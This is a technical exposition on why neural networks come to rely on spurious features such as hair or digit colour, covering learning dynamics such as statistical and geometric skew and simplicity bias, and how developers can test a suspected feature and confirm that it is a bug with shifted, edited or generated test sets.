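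That last conclusion needs qualifying because the formula treats r and z as separate inputs, while a network receives only pixels. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the two are mixed. The task is to predict a number y from two measurements, y − z plus a lot of noise and y + z plus a little noise. Even if z is unrelated to y, the best prediction gives more weight to the less noisy measurement, so z does not cancel out and the prediction depends on it. Marginal reliance is a failure of learning only if the network could have separated the relevant feature from the irrelevant one without losing information.

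### How early the two kinds of reliance appear

Hu and colleagues tracked the accuracy of ResNet18 over its first 1,000 training steps, with 16 images per step. The accuracies they describe match those in their face experiments. When hair colour matched gender in training, held-out accuracy reached about 95% in the early steps, while out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was about 20%. After about 200 steps, held-out accuracy levelled off, and OOD accuracy recovered slightly but stayed below 50%.

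Two hundred steps cover 3,200 images, so if the training set contained about half of the 9,600 faces, the network had not yet seen every training image. The recovery was also small, since the fully trained ResNet18 scored 25.27% on the reversed faces.

When hair colour was uninformative, the gap between held-out and OOD accuracy was small and opened later in training. Hu and colleagues conclude that networks learn marginal spurious correlations more slowly. The log-odds formula offers a reason, since using hair colour lowers the training loss immediately when the colour is predictive but not at all when it is uninformative.

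### Digits in a single colour

To isolate marginal reliance, Hu and colleagues removed all variation in colour from the training data. They made four copies of a set of 1,000 MNIST digits, one in red, one in yellow, one in green and one in blue. They trained a network on one copy and tested it on the others, then repeated the experiment with the full MNIST dataset. They used ResNet18 and a much smaller two-layer convolutional network.

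The table gives accuracy in per cent for each test colour. The printed drop is the average relative loss of accuracy, and the last column is a recalculation.

| Network | Training digits | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue | Printed drop | Recalculated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1,000 red | 98.90 | 27.10 | 11.60 | 9.10 | 62.92 | 83.9 |
| ResNet18 | 1,000 yellow | 34.80 | 98.80 | 42.70 | 28.70 | 48.13 | 64.2 |
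| ResNet18 | 1,000 green | 14.40 | 19.90 | 99.10 | 14.00 | 62.82 | 83.8 |
| ResNet18 | 1,000 blue | 23.10 | 12.40 | 18.40 | 99.10 | 61.40 | 81.9 |
| ResNet18 | All, red | 99.95 | 59.70 | 72.81 | 85.75 | 20.40 | 27.2 |
| ResNet18 | All, yellow | 45.72 | 99.91 | 76.34 | 30.81 | 36.75 | 49.0 |
| ResNet18 | All, green | 57.75 | 83.19 | 99.92 | 68.43 | 22.61 | 30.2 |
| ResNet18 | All, blue | 22.19 | 34.52 | 87.54 | 99.89 | 38.90 | 51.9 |
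| Small network | 1,000 red | 91.90 | 89.60 | 47.10 | 35.20 | 28.24 | 37.6 |
| Small network | 1,000 yellow | 75.10 | 91.60 | 88.60 | 27.30 | 22.87 | 30.5 |
| Small network | 1,000 green | 80.20 | 90.70 | 92.80 | 62.00 | 12.26 | 16.3 |
| Small network | 1,000 blue | 90.40 | 86.50 | 67.30 | 97.60 | 12.26 | 16.6 |
| Small network | All, red | 99.90 | 93.16 | 42.86 | 82.95 | 20.20 | 26.9 |
| Small network | All, yellow | 98.62 | 99.91 | 98.15 | 53.33 | 12.42 | 16.6 |
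| Small network | All, green | 14.19 | 88.74 | 99.90 | 29.90 | 41.76 | 55.7 |
| Small network | All, blue | 99.23 | 89.52 | 29.00 | 99.87 | 20.49 | 27.3 |

The printed drops are too small. For ResNet18 trained on 1,000 red digits, the relative losses on yellow, green and blue are 72.6%, 88.3% and 90.8%. Their average is 83.9%, but the printed figure is 62.92%, their sum divided by four. Hu and colleagues evidently counted the training colour as a fourth test with no loss. The small network's printed drop for 1,000 blue digits also repeats the figure from the row above. By their method, it should be 12.45.

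The drops are large even though the other copies contain the same handwriting. ResNet18 trained on 1,000 red digits did no better than guessing on green and blue ones. The scores on the training colour may come partly from digits the network had trained on, since 99.9% would be unusually high for a two-layer network on unseen MNIST digits. That would make the scores poor measures of held-out accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why recolouring a digit changes the answer.

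#### More data and larger networks

Hu and colleagues conclude that more training data reduces marginal reliance. The ResNet18 results support this, with an average recalculated drop of 78.4% for 1,000 digits and 39.6% for the full dataset. But the small network's average drop rose from 25.3% to 31.6%, because the drop grew more for green and blue than it shrank for red and yellow. On green it rose from 16.3% to 55.7%.

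The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. If the number of passes through the data stayed the same, the networks trained on all the digits received about 60 times as many updates.

They also conclude that larger networks are more prone to marginal reliance. With 1,000 digits, ResNet18 did worse than the small network by a wide margin for every training colour. With the full dataset, ResNet18 did worse on yellow and blue, the two were almost equal on red, and the small network did much worse on green. Two networks are also too few to isolate the effect of size, because they differ in design as well.

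### Whether a constant colour can be a correlation

A colour that never varies in training cannot help a network tell a 3 from an 8. The experiment still satisfies P(yᵢ | z) = P(yⱼ | z) if the ten digits are equally common. But the definition also requires that the network use colour to tell labels apart, which is doubtful here. The network may instead be failing because the inputs are unlike any it has trained on.

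Empty colour channels are one possible cause of this. A digital image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. If the digits are pure colours on black, a red digit has zeros throughout its green and blue channels. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights for an empty channel stay at their random starting values. When the network then receives a green digit, the whole image passes through weights that training never adjusted.

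This explanation predicts an order, because yellow light is a mixture of red and green:

- A network trained on red or green should do best on yellow, which fills the channel it knows.
- A network trained on yellow should do worst on blue, which fills only the channel it doesn't know.
- A network trained on blue should do badly on all the other colours.

Of the 12 rows for training on red, yellow or green, 11 have the predicted best or worst colour, where chance would give about four. The exception is ResNet18 trained on all the red digits, which did worst on yellow. The blue rows fit less well. ResNet18 trained on 1,000 blue digits scored 12% to 23% on the other colours, as predicted, but the small network trained on all the blue digits scored 99.23% on red. Untrained weights should hardly ever do that well, so unless the colours were not pure, empty channels are probably only part of the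 explanation. Brightness could also explain some of the order, because yellow is the brightest of the four colours and blue the darkest.

#### Shape that depends on colour

Networks can fail in the same way when no channel is empty during training. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) put one copy of each MNIST digit in each of two channels. In training, the copy in the first channel was always stronger. At test time, the digit appeared only in the second channel, and accuracy dropped. It dropped much less when the two training copies were equally strong, or when some training digits were stronger in the second channel.

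They explain this using the sum and the difference of the two channels. The sum is the same image however the digit is divided between the channels, so a network that used only the sum would be unaffected by the shift. The difference is also a picture of the digit, and in training it predicts the label just as well. When the digit moves to the other channel, the difference changes sign, and a network that relies on it makes errors.

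In the single-colour experiment, a network trained on red digits can recognise shape as it appears in the red channel, which predicts the label almost perfectly in training. The label is therefore correlated with a colour-dependent version of the shape, but not with colour itself.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They added a line to the third colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its label, and made the line brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27 points. They then erased the original picture from the third channel, leaving only the line, and trained the network again. This time, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy. The first network had relied on the faint picture behind the line and, as a result, also depended on the line, which is the kind of mixing that Puli and colleagues describe.

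### How a partly predictive feature gets in

Hu and colleagues attribute marginal reliance to gradient descent, which converges slowly and usually stops short of the best parameters. Nagarajan and colleagues worked out how slow convergence affects the use of an irrelevant feature, and their result doesn't support this explanation when the feature is uninformative.

They study tasks that should be easy. Their assumptions are close to those behind the three kinds of shift, with two differences: the relevant feature completely determines the label, and the irrelevant feature has only two values in training and usually matches the label. An ideal classifier would ignore the irrelevant feature, but ordinary training gives it weight for two reasons.

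#### Statistical skew

Suppose the labels are −1 and 1. The relevant feature r always equals the label, and the irrelevant feature z equals it with probability p and is its negative otherwise. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w_r r + w_z z. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent lowers the exponential loss, which is e raised to the power −y(w_r r + w_z z), in very small steps. If t is the training time, meaning the step size multiplied by the number of steps, the weights follow

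w_r + w_z = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_r − w_z = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The ratio w_z / w_r measures reliance on the irrelevant feature. These values follow from the two equations:

| Training time t | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

At the start, every example has the same loss, so the first updates follow the average association between each feature and the label. For z, this average is 2p − 1. Later updates would remove the unwanted weight, but by then the loss on every example is small, so the updates are small too. The ratio therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln t. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew.

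The classifier still gets every training example right, because w_r is always larger than w_z. But with a ratio of 0.43, the irrelevant feature z would outweigh the relevant one if it became two and a half times as strong as in training.

When p is 0.5, the feature is uninformative and its weight stays at zero. So slow convergence explains lingering conditional reliance but not marginal reliance, at least for linear classifiers whose relevant and irrelevant features are separate.

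To look for statistical skew in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced training set of 60,000 images by pairing each of 30,000 digits with both values of an irrelevant feature. They made a second set by duplicating images whose irrelevant feature matched the label, until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no information and do not change which boundaries separate the classes, but the network trained on the second set was more vulnerable to shifts in the irrelevant feature. They found the same with a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

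#### Geometric skew

Training for longer does not always help. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label, and it can rely on the irrelevant feature too.

Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that separating a larger training set requires larger weights, and they suspect this is because larger sets contain more difficult examples. Suppose most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that uses only shape needs weights large enough to separate all the animals. One that also uses the background needs shape mainly for the few exceptions, so smaller shape weights are enough. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background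 as well.

Let κ be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the animals. If the background is coded as −1 or 1, their theorem says that the background's weight w satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w ≤ 1/κ − 1.

For κ = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then lowers a typical animal's score by 2w, which is at least 1.2, so any animal whose score was exactly 1 is misclassified. If the exceptions are as hard to separate as the whole set, κ is 1, the upper limit on w is zero, and the classifier ignores the background. The lower limit is informative only when κ is below 0.25, so the theorem leaves a wide range, between 0.25 and 1, where reliance on the background could be strong or absent.

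Geometric skew can also produce what looks like marginal reliance. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs independently of the label. About 20 of the 18,000 training images were greenish and the rest bluish. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points on greenish test images. Tint did not predict the animal, but the difference between the blue and green channels did, except in the greenish training images, where its sign was reversed. So few exceptions make κ small. The drop in accuracy shrank when greenish images made up 10% of the training set.

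They prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the irrelevant feature when both skews are absent and the task meets all their conditions. They don't claim the same for deep networks on harder tasks, where factors other than the two skews can also cause this reliance.

### Why some features come first

When hair colour and the face both perfectly predict gender in the training data, neither the log-odds formula nor the need to fit exceptions explains which one the network will use. The usual explanation for why it relies on hair colour is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Hair colour is the simpler pattern because it appears as a large patch of similar pixels, whereas recognising gender from a face requires combining many small details.

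*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small two-layer network. Each input is a list of d entries that are −1 or 1. The label is 1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match (the XOR rule). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the irrelevant feature, and it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

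Training goes through three stages:

1. The neurons quickly line up so that each one's response to the third entry pushes the output in the direction that matches the label.
2. The weight on the third entry grows exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but the extra push it receives at each step is smaller by a factor of roughly √d.
3. The network now classifies most examples correctly and confidently, and such examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The XOR feature practically stops growing.

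Even with enough data to learn XOR if the third entry were noise, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third entry equals the label and 0% on the exceptions. The proof requires exceptions to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1 / log d as the input length d grows.

For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. In the calculation, the contribution of the third entry settles at ln((1 − λ) / λ), which is the term for Z in the log-odds formula and equals ln 9 when the irrelevant feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. So the neuron first learns to use the irrelevant feature as would be ideal if it were the only feature. The XOR feature then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ) / λ) until it overtakes the irrelevant one.

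If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this takes about 13 units of training time when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 59 units at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. In the simulations, networks with enough exceptions eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly. They also kept the irrelevant feature in a separate set of neurons.

With no exceptions, the growth rate in this calculation is zero. That is consistent with OOD accuracy staying below 50% on the reversed faces, if hair colour always matched gender in that training set. It doesn't explain the small recovery after 200 steps, but classifying faces is not an XOR problem, and the network may have been learning easier facial cues.

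#### What makes a feature prominent

Other recent theories also describe networks that learn features one at a time. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a 2025 theory of two-layer networks, the loss hardly changes for long stretches of training, then drops suddenly each time the network learns a new feature. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified model of attention, a component of language models. This model always learns the most prominent remaining feature next.

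For deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, "prominent" has an exact meaning. The relationship between inputs and outputs splits into independent components, each with a strength s, called its singular value. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes the classical result that gradient descent learns these components in order of strength, each in time proportional to 1/s, so a component ten times weaker takes ten times as long. If training stops once an irrelevant but strong component has brought the loss down, the network may never learn the weaker ones.

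This order depends on the training algorithm as well as the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* also considers spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of a newer algorithm called Muon. Spectral gradient descent learns all the components at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to √s and the weak ones finish first. Muon may still rely on spurious features, since the paper cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can increase this reliance. The paper also warns that simplicity bias often helps, because learning simple patterns first can prepare a network for harder ones.

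*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the order of learning causes the problem. After training a network, the researchers identified the strongest directions in its weights and trained again while blocking updates along those directions. The network then learned more complex features from the same data, even though the researchers hadn't specified which features were irrelevant. Ordinary training had stopped at a minimal set of features that solved the task. They showed this on a difficult test problem, so it's unclear how often it holds for ordinary photographs.

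The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also affects which features a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on datasets where the relevant feature determined the label and a simpler feature usually matched the label. The exceptions made up 2.5% of the training images in some datasets and 10% in others. Networks trained with a large learning rate relied more on the relevant feature and did better when the simpler feature was no longer correlated with the label.

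They attribute much of this to exceptions that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Under the usual loss functions, a confident mistake produces a large gradient, while a confident correct answer produces almost none. A few exceptions can therefore influence training out of proportion to their number, especially when each step is large. This agrees with the XOR model, in which the exceptions determine how soon the relevant feature catches up. If so, a larger learning rate should help least when the training data contain no exceptions, as with faces whose hair colour always matches their gender.

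## Testing a suspected feature and confirming that it is a bug

A developer who knows why networks pick up irrelevant features still has to find out which one a particular network relies on. Hu and colleagues borrow a term from software engineering and call an irrelevant feature a bug if it significantly undermines the model's performance. They propose finding bugs by shifting suspected features and checking whether accuracy falls. They discuss this procedure but do not run all of it on a list of candidates. They also do not say how large a loss counts as significant, so the developer has to decide before testing, for instance, that a loss of under five points is tolerable.

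### The procedure in order

1. List the candidate irrelevant features. For recognising gender in photographs, Hu and colleagues suggest facial expression, hair colour and what the person is wearing. Features that don't predict the label in the training data belong on the list too, because a network can have trouble with new values of them.
2. Record the value of one candidate feature for every image in the test pool, by hand or with a small classifier.
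3. Build test sets that shift this feature and nothing else, with marginal and conditional shifts of several severities. The network must not have trained on any of the images.
4. Measure accuracy for each combination of label and feature value, as well as overall.
5. Decide whether the loss is large enough to matter and which kind of reliance it points to.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the next candidate.

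A small classifier saves labour, but its mistakes distort the test most in rare groups. If it mislabels 5% of 1,900 dark-haired men as blond, it adds 95 images to a group that may contain only 100 men who are actually blond, and the test will then understate the problem.

Testing many candidate features creates false alarms by chance. With gender as the label, CelebA's annotations supply 39 candidates, and testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about two even if none of them mattered. To address this problem for text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) divides the training examples into two parts and uses the first to test whether each candidate pattern, such as the presence of a certain word, is associated with a label. A standard correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the patterns that pass. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest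 and compares the kth with kα/m, where α is the tolerated share. *UNMASK* then repeats the test on the second part and keeps only the patterns that pass again.

These tests show that a feature is associated with the label in the data, but not that the network relies on it. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A classifier trained on MNLI may or may not use this association. The filter also removes every pattern unrelated to the label, so it could not find marginal reliance.

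Shifting one feature at a time makes it easy to tell which feature caused a drop in accuracy, but it can miss a bug when either of two features is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a network classifies a person as a woman if the photo shows either long hair or lipstick. Changing only the hair will leave most of its answers unchanged. A developer who finds no drop in accuracy from shifting either feature alone should therefore also shift both together if they usually occur together in the training data.

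### An invented example with hair colour

Suppose a developer has two networks that classify faces as men or women, both trained on the same 3,600 photographs. Most of the black-haired people in these photographs are men, most of the blond people are women, the brown-haired people are evenly split between men and women, and nobody has grey hair. The test set has 1,200 new photographs for each combination of gender and hair colour. All the numbers in the table are invented.

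| Hair colour | Training photographs (men / women) | Network A, men | Network A, women | Network B, men | Network B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,140 / 60 | 97% | 96% | 98% | 71% |
| Blond | 60 / 1,140 | 96% | 97% | 68% | 98% |
| Brown | 600 / 600 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Grey | 0 / 0 | 85% | 84% | 95% | 94% |

On held-out photographs with the same mix as the training data, network A would score 97.0% and network B 96.4%, so the ordinary test would give almost no sign of a problem in either.

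Network A loses about 12 points on grey hair for both men and women. It recognises faces less well when their hair colour was missing from the training data, but it does not treat grey hair as a sign of either gender, which suggests marginal reliance. Network B performs well on grey hair but fails on black-haired women and blond men. Their hair colour contradicts the pattern in the training data, so these failures suggest conditional reliance.

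Real results will often be less tidy. If only grey-haired women had a low score, the network might be treating grey like black, which it associates with men, or the photographs of grey-haired women might be harder. If women of every hair colour had a low score, hair colour would be an unlikely cause. One way to separate hair colour from a general tendency to answer "man" is to add two gaps:

(black-haired men − black-haired women) + (blond women − blond men).

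A general preference for one gender raises one gap and lowers the other by about the same amount, so it largely cancels in their sum, which is 2 points for network A and 57 for network B.

Ravuru and Srivastava screen text classifiers with a similar comparison. For a cue associated with one label, they take the examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and check whether the classifier assigns the associated label more often there than when the cue is absent. In the example, network B classifies 29% of black-haired women as men, compared with 4% of brown-haired women.

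Hu and colleagues' published results cannot support this kind of diagnosis because they are averages over a whole test set. For example, the average for the brown-haired and grey-haired faces does not show whether accuracy fell equally for men and women.

#### How many photographs each group needs

At 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way with 1,200 images and 10 points with 50.

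Network A's loss on grey hair, averaged over both genders and compared with all the familiar colours, is 12 points. With only 50 images per group, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so a developer could not be confident that the loss exceeded a five-point threshold. Network B's sum of 57 would have a margin of about 19, so its problem would still be obvious. Small groups are enough to detect severe conditional reliance, but usually not to measure it or to rule out a milder bug.

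These margins account for the choice of test images but not for random variation between training runs. To find out whether the training recipe produces the bug, the developer needs to test several networks trained with it.

### Graded severity

Hu and colleagues recommend testing at several levels of shift, since nobody knows how severe the shift will be once a model is in use. They built four levels of marginal shift by varying the proportions of the hair or digit colours, and six levels of conditional shift by varying how strongly colour was correlated with the label. Accuracy fell almost linearly as the marginal shift grew. With increasing conditional shift, it changed little at first and then dropped sharply at the late levels. They plot these results but don't report the accuracies or the proportions at each level.

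They also say the changes are "in the datasets", which could mean the training data, the test data or both, and how to read the curves depends on which. If one trained network is tested on a series of test sets, its accuracy is again the average of its group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. The group accuracies are fixed apart from sampling error, so the average changes linearly with the shares. For network B, accuracy on black-haired and blond faces would be 98% with no contradicting faces, 83.8% when they make up half of the test set and 69.5% when they make up all of it.

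Changing the test data in even steps would therefore produce a straight line under marginal shift. The network would be the same throughout, so the line would not show that it was "progressively more influenced" by the irrelevant feature, which is how Hu and colleagues interpret it. A flat stretch followed by a sharp drop cannot come from even steps in the test data alone, so either the conditional levels were unevenly spaced or Hu and colleagues retrained the networks with a different correlation at each level.

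#### Whether the log-odds formula explains the threshold

If the training data changed, the log-odds formula given earlier predicts a curve of about the right shape. Suppose hair has two colours, and its colour agrees with gender in a share p of the training faces but in none of the test faces. The ideal classifier for the training data then misclassifies a test face when the evidence from the face is weaker than the evidence from the hair, which is ln(p / (1 − p)).

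The table assumes that the strength of the evidence from faces follows two overlapping bell curves, and that faces alone would give 97% accuracy.

| Agreement of colour with gender in training (p) | Evidence from hair colour | Accuracy on contradicting faces |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97.0% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 95.1% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 90.3% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 74.5% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 51.8% |

With six evenly spaced levels from 50% to 100%, the ideal classifier would lose less than seven points of accuracy over the first five. Its accuracy would collapse at the sixth, where colour always predicts the label and no evidence from the face can outweigh it. This resembles what Hu and colleagues describe, but it is only a possible explanation, because real networks rely more on partly predictive features than the ideal classifier does and should start to lose accuracy sooner.

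The threshold also depends on how prominent the feature is. Nagarajan and colleagues found that exceptions must be rarer for a spurious feature of smaller magnitude to cause similar harm, as in their tinted photographs of cats and dogs. A threshold measured for vivid digit colours is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for a faint tint.

A developer can use either kind of grading, but they measure different things. For a finished network, a developer can calculate accuracy at every severity from one accurate table of group accuracies, without separate test sets. Retraining at several levels of correlation takes much more computation, but it indicates how lopsided the training data can be before the network starts to depend on the feature.

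### When a test set can reveal the problem

A test set's shift can be too mild to make a model that relies on an irrelevant feature score worse than one that doesn't. In the two-colour digits, for example, the colour rule is still more accurate than the shape rule when colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many popular benchmarks have this weakness. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and call a benchmark misspecified if it lacks such shifts.

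Let f_R be the best classifier that uses only the relevant features, and f_RZ the best one for the training data that also uses the irrelevant ones. The property that a test set needs is

accuracy of f_R on the test set > accuracy of f_RZ on the test set.

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies two changes that can cause this. The correlation between the irrelevant features and the label can reverse, or their signal-to-noise ratio can fall far enough.

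Both appear in a simple case with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The label y is −1 or 1, equally often. In training, R is on average ay and Z is on average by, and each varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Given the label, R and Z are independent bell curves, and a and b are positive. The best classifier for these data predicts the sign of aR + bZ. At test, the average of Z becomes cy and its standard deviation becomes τ, while R stays the same. With Φ as in the probit transform, the two accuracies are

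- Φ(a) for the classifier that uses only R, and
- Φ((a² + bc) / √(a² + b²τ²)) for the classifier that uses both.

Using Z therefore costs accuracy when

a² + bc < a√(a² + b²τ²).

The condition always holds when c is negative, meaning the correlation has reversed. If c stays positive, the condition holds only when c is small or τ is large.

When a = b = 1, the classifier that uses both features has 92.1% accuracy in training, and the one that uses only R has 84.1%. If c falls to 0.7 at test and τ stays at 1, the first classifier drops to 88.5% but is still more accurate than the second. With τ at 1, it becomes the less accurate of the two only if c falls below 0.41. With c at 1, this happens only if the noise in Z increases until τ exceeds 1.73.

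Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, show the same point with simulated data. They generate an outcome y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where they treat the feature x as causal and the set of features r as non-causal. In training, s = 1. A regression on all the features predicts better than one on x alone if s is still 1 at test, and worse if s is −1. They use this result to explain why, in a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt, models limited to causal features did worse in new settings than models with every feature. In the datasets with the largest gaps, the relationship between many of the non-causal features and the outcome had hardly changed.

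Averaging over several test conditions can make a failure look smaller. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard algorithms do badly on the original Colored MNIST only in the condition with reversed colours. The other two conditions could not have revealed the problem, so averaging over all three would understate it.

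#### The audit of existing benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows it cannot meet those conditions. The team audited leading datasets and found that most show it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes this work and reports that the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used suites. It also reports that the team found spurious correlations to be a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites.

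Such benchmarks may still be useful for choosing a model if the shift in use resembles the one in the benchmark, but they cannot establish that the model doesn't rely on spurious features. Stanford HAI's article gives the example of a 2019 study of X-rays for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Testing the network at another hospital would not expose this fault if most patients there already had tubes, even if the scanners were very different.

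The absence of a line is weaker evidence. Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy labels and nuisance features can also break the relationship, so a benchmark without a line isn't necessarily a good test of the feature the developer suspects.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers look for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change how features correlate with labels without anyone arranging it. For example, a face mask in a photograph may be a good sign of a hospital until a pandemic begins. Both the photographs and the size of the shift are real. But the same event may change many other things, including who is in the photographs, so the developer still has to find out which change caused any drop in accuracy.

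A developer who has labels for the suspected feature can detect reliance on it more easily than these benchmarks can. Comparing accuracy across groups will reveal that reliance even if the shift is too mild for the feature to lower overall accuracy much, provided that enough test images don't follow the training pattern.

### Re-sampled, edited and generated images

There are three ways to obtain those images. The developer can select existing photographs, edit them, or generate new ones.

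Re-sampled photographs give the best estimate of the loss on real inputs, but other features are correlated with the chosen one, as age is with grey hair. Some groups may also be too small, like the 60 black-haired women in the invented training set.

A developer can test a suspected feature by editing it in a photograph and running the network on both versions. Current image editors accept written instructions, such as a request to turn a person's black hair grey. The face, pose and background should stay the same, so the hair is much more likely to be the cause of any change in the network's answer. The edit can still leave the eyebrows dark, which is unusual with grey hair, or alter the skin as well.

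Ravuru and Srivastava check each edit before they use it. One language model, GPT-4o, rewrites a text to remove the suspected pattern with as few changes as possible. A program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the meaning that determines the label is the same. If either check fails, the first model tries again with a record of its earlier attempts. For each accepted pair, they calculate

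Δp = p(associated label | edited text) − p(associated label | original text).

They count the pattern as a feature that the classifier uses if the average Δp is substantially negative and a paired test finds it statistically significant. Working with probabilities also reveals influences too weak to change the classifier's answer.

For BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, the edits confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. RoBERTa did not respond to the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used, despite having the same training data. The edits confirmed none of the candidate patterns for classifiers of positive and negative reviews. A developer therefore has to test each model and cannot infer a bug from the training data alone.

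When several patterns occur in one text, however, their method by default removes them together and attributes the change in probability to each one, even though only one may have caused it. For Civil Comments they also used a stricter version that removes one pattern and preserves the others, which is better whenever the goal is to identify the feature at fault.

A text-to-image model can generate as many examples as needed of groups that are rare in the available photographs, such as young men with grey hair or cows on a beach. The developer has less control over the rest of the image. The generator has learned correlations of its own, so a request for grey hair may also produce older faces, even if the prompt specifies an age. The label will also be wrong if the generator doesn't follow the prompt, so people should check a sample of the images.

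Networks may also do worse on generated images in general. To measure this, the developer can generate familiar combinations as well. If accuracy is 97% on real black-haired men, 91% on generated black-haired men and 80% on generated grey-haired men, only the 11-point difference between the two generated groups could be due to hair colour.

A feature that seems serious is worth testing with more than one kind of image. Suppose network A loses 12 points on re-sampled photographs of grey-haired people but only 4 points when an editor turns black hair grey. The remaining 8 points may come from age or something else that accompanies grey hair, though an unconvincing edit could also be responsible.

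### False bugs

A network can lose accuracy after a shift without having learned the wrong feature. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, distinguishes the degradation that a change in recording conditions causes in almost any model from the selective failure caused by reliance on a shortcut. The table gives controls for three common false alarms in the test of hair colour.

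| Other explanation | Control | Result if hair colour is at fault | Result if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correlated feature, such as age | Compare faces of the same age | The loss remains | The loss shrinks or disappears |
| Traces left by the editor | Edit the hair, then edit it back to its original colour | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Harder images | Test a second network, trained on balanced hair colours, on the same images | The second network loses much less | Both lose about the same |

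#### Correlated features

Matching on age works only for features that someone has recorded. Even then, the developer may have to discard most of the photographs, because few young people have grey hair. Editing only the hair avoids this. The developer can also learn from the opposite edit, adding wrinkles while leaving the hair black.

A shift in the causal features can make them look like bugs. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) describes a statistical test for features whose influence on a model varies between settings. The test assumes that the causal features stay the same while the spurious ones shift. If the mix of patients changes between hospitals, the causal features shift too, and the test may wrongly flag them. Before concluding that a spurious feature is at fault, the developer should check whether the causal features have the same distribution in both test groups. For X-rays,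 that could mean comparing patients with equally severe disease.

#### Traces of editing

Restoring the original colour means editing the photograph twice, so it should leave at least as many traces as a single edit. If the network still recognises the person correctly, the traces are probably harmless. The developer can also compare edits that create a match with edits that create a contradiction. Turning a black-haired woman blond should raise network B's accuracy, and turning a blond woman's hair black should lower it. Editing traces alone could hardly explain both results, because they would normally lower accuracy in both cases.

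#### Harder images

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the drop in accuracy on some shifted datasets to a larger share of difficult images. It measures difficulty with a confusion score, calculated for each image from a model's class probabilities. The shifted datasets had higher average scores than the ordinary test set, and images with higher scores had higher error rates.

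However, a loss that disappears when test groups are matched on such a score was not necessarily due to difficulty alone. The score measures how far correlations from the training data are present in an image, and some of these correlations are spurious. A ship on land may have a high score because the network expects ships at sea, and matching on the score would then hide the bug. Ratings from people, or the second network in the table, give a more independent measure of difficulty.

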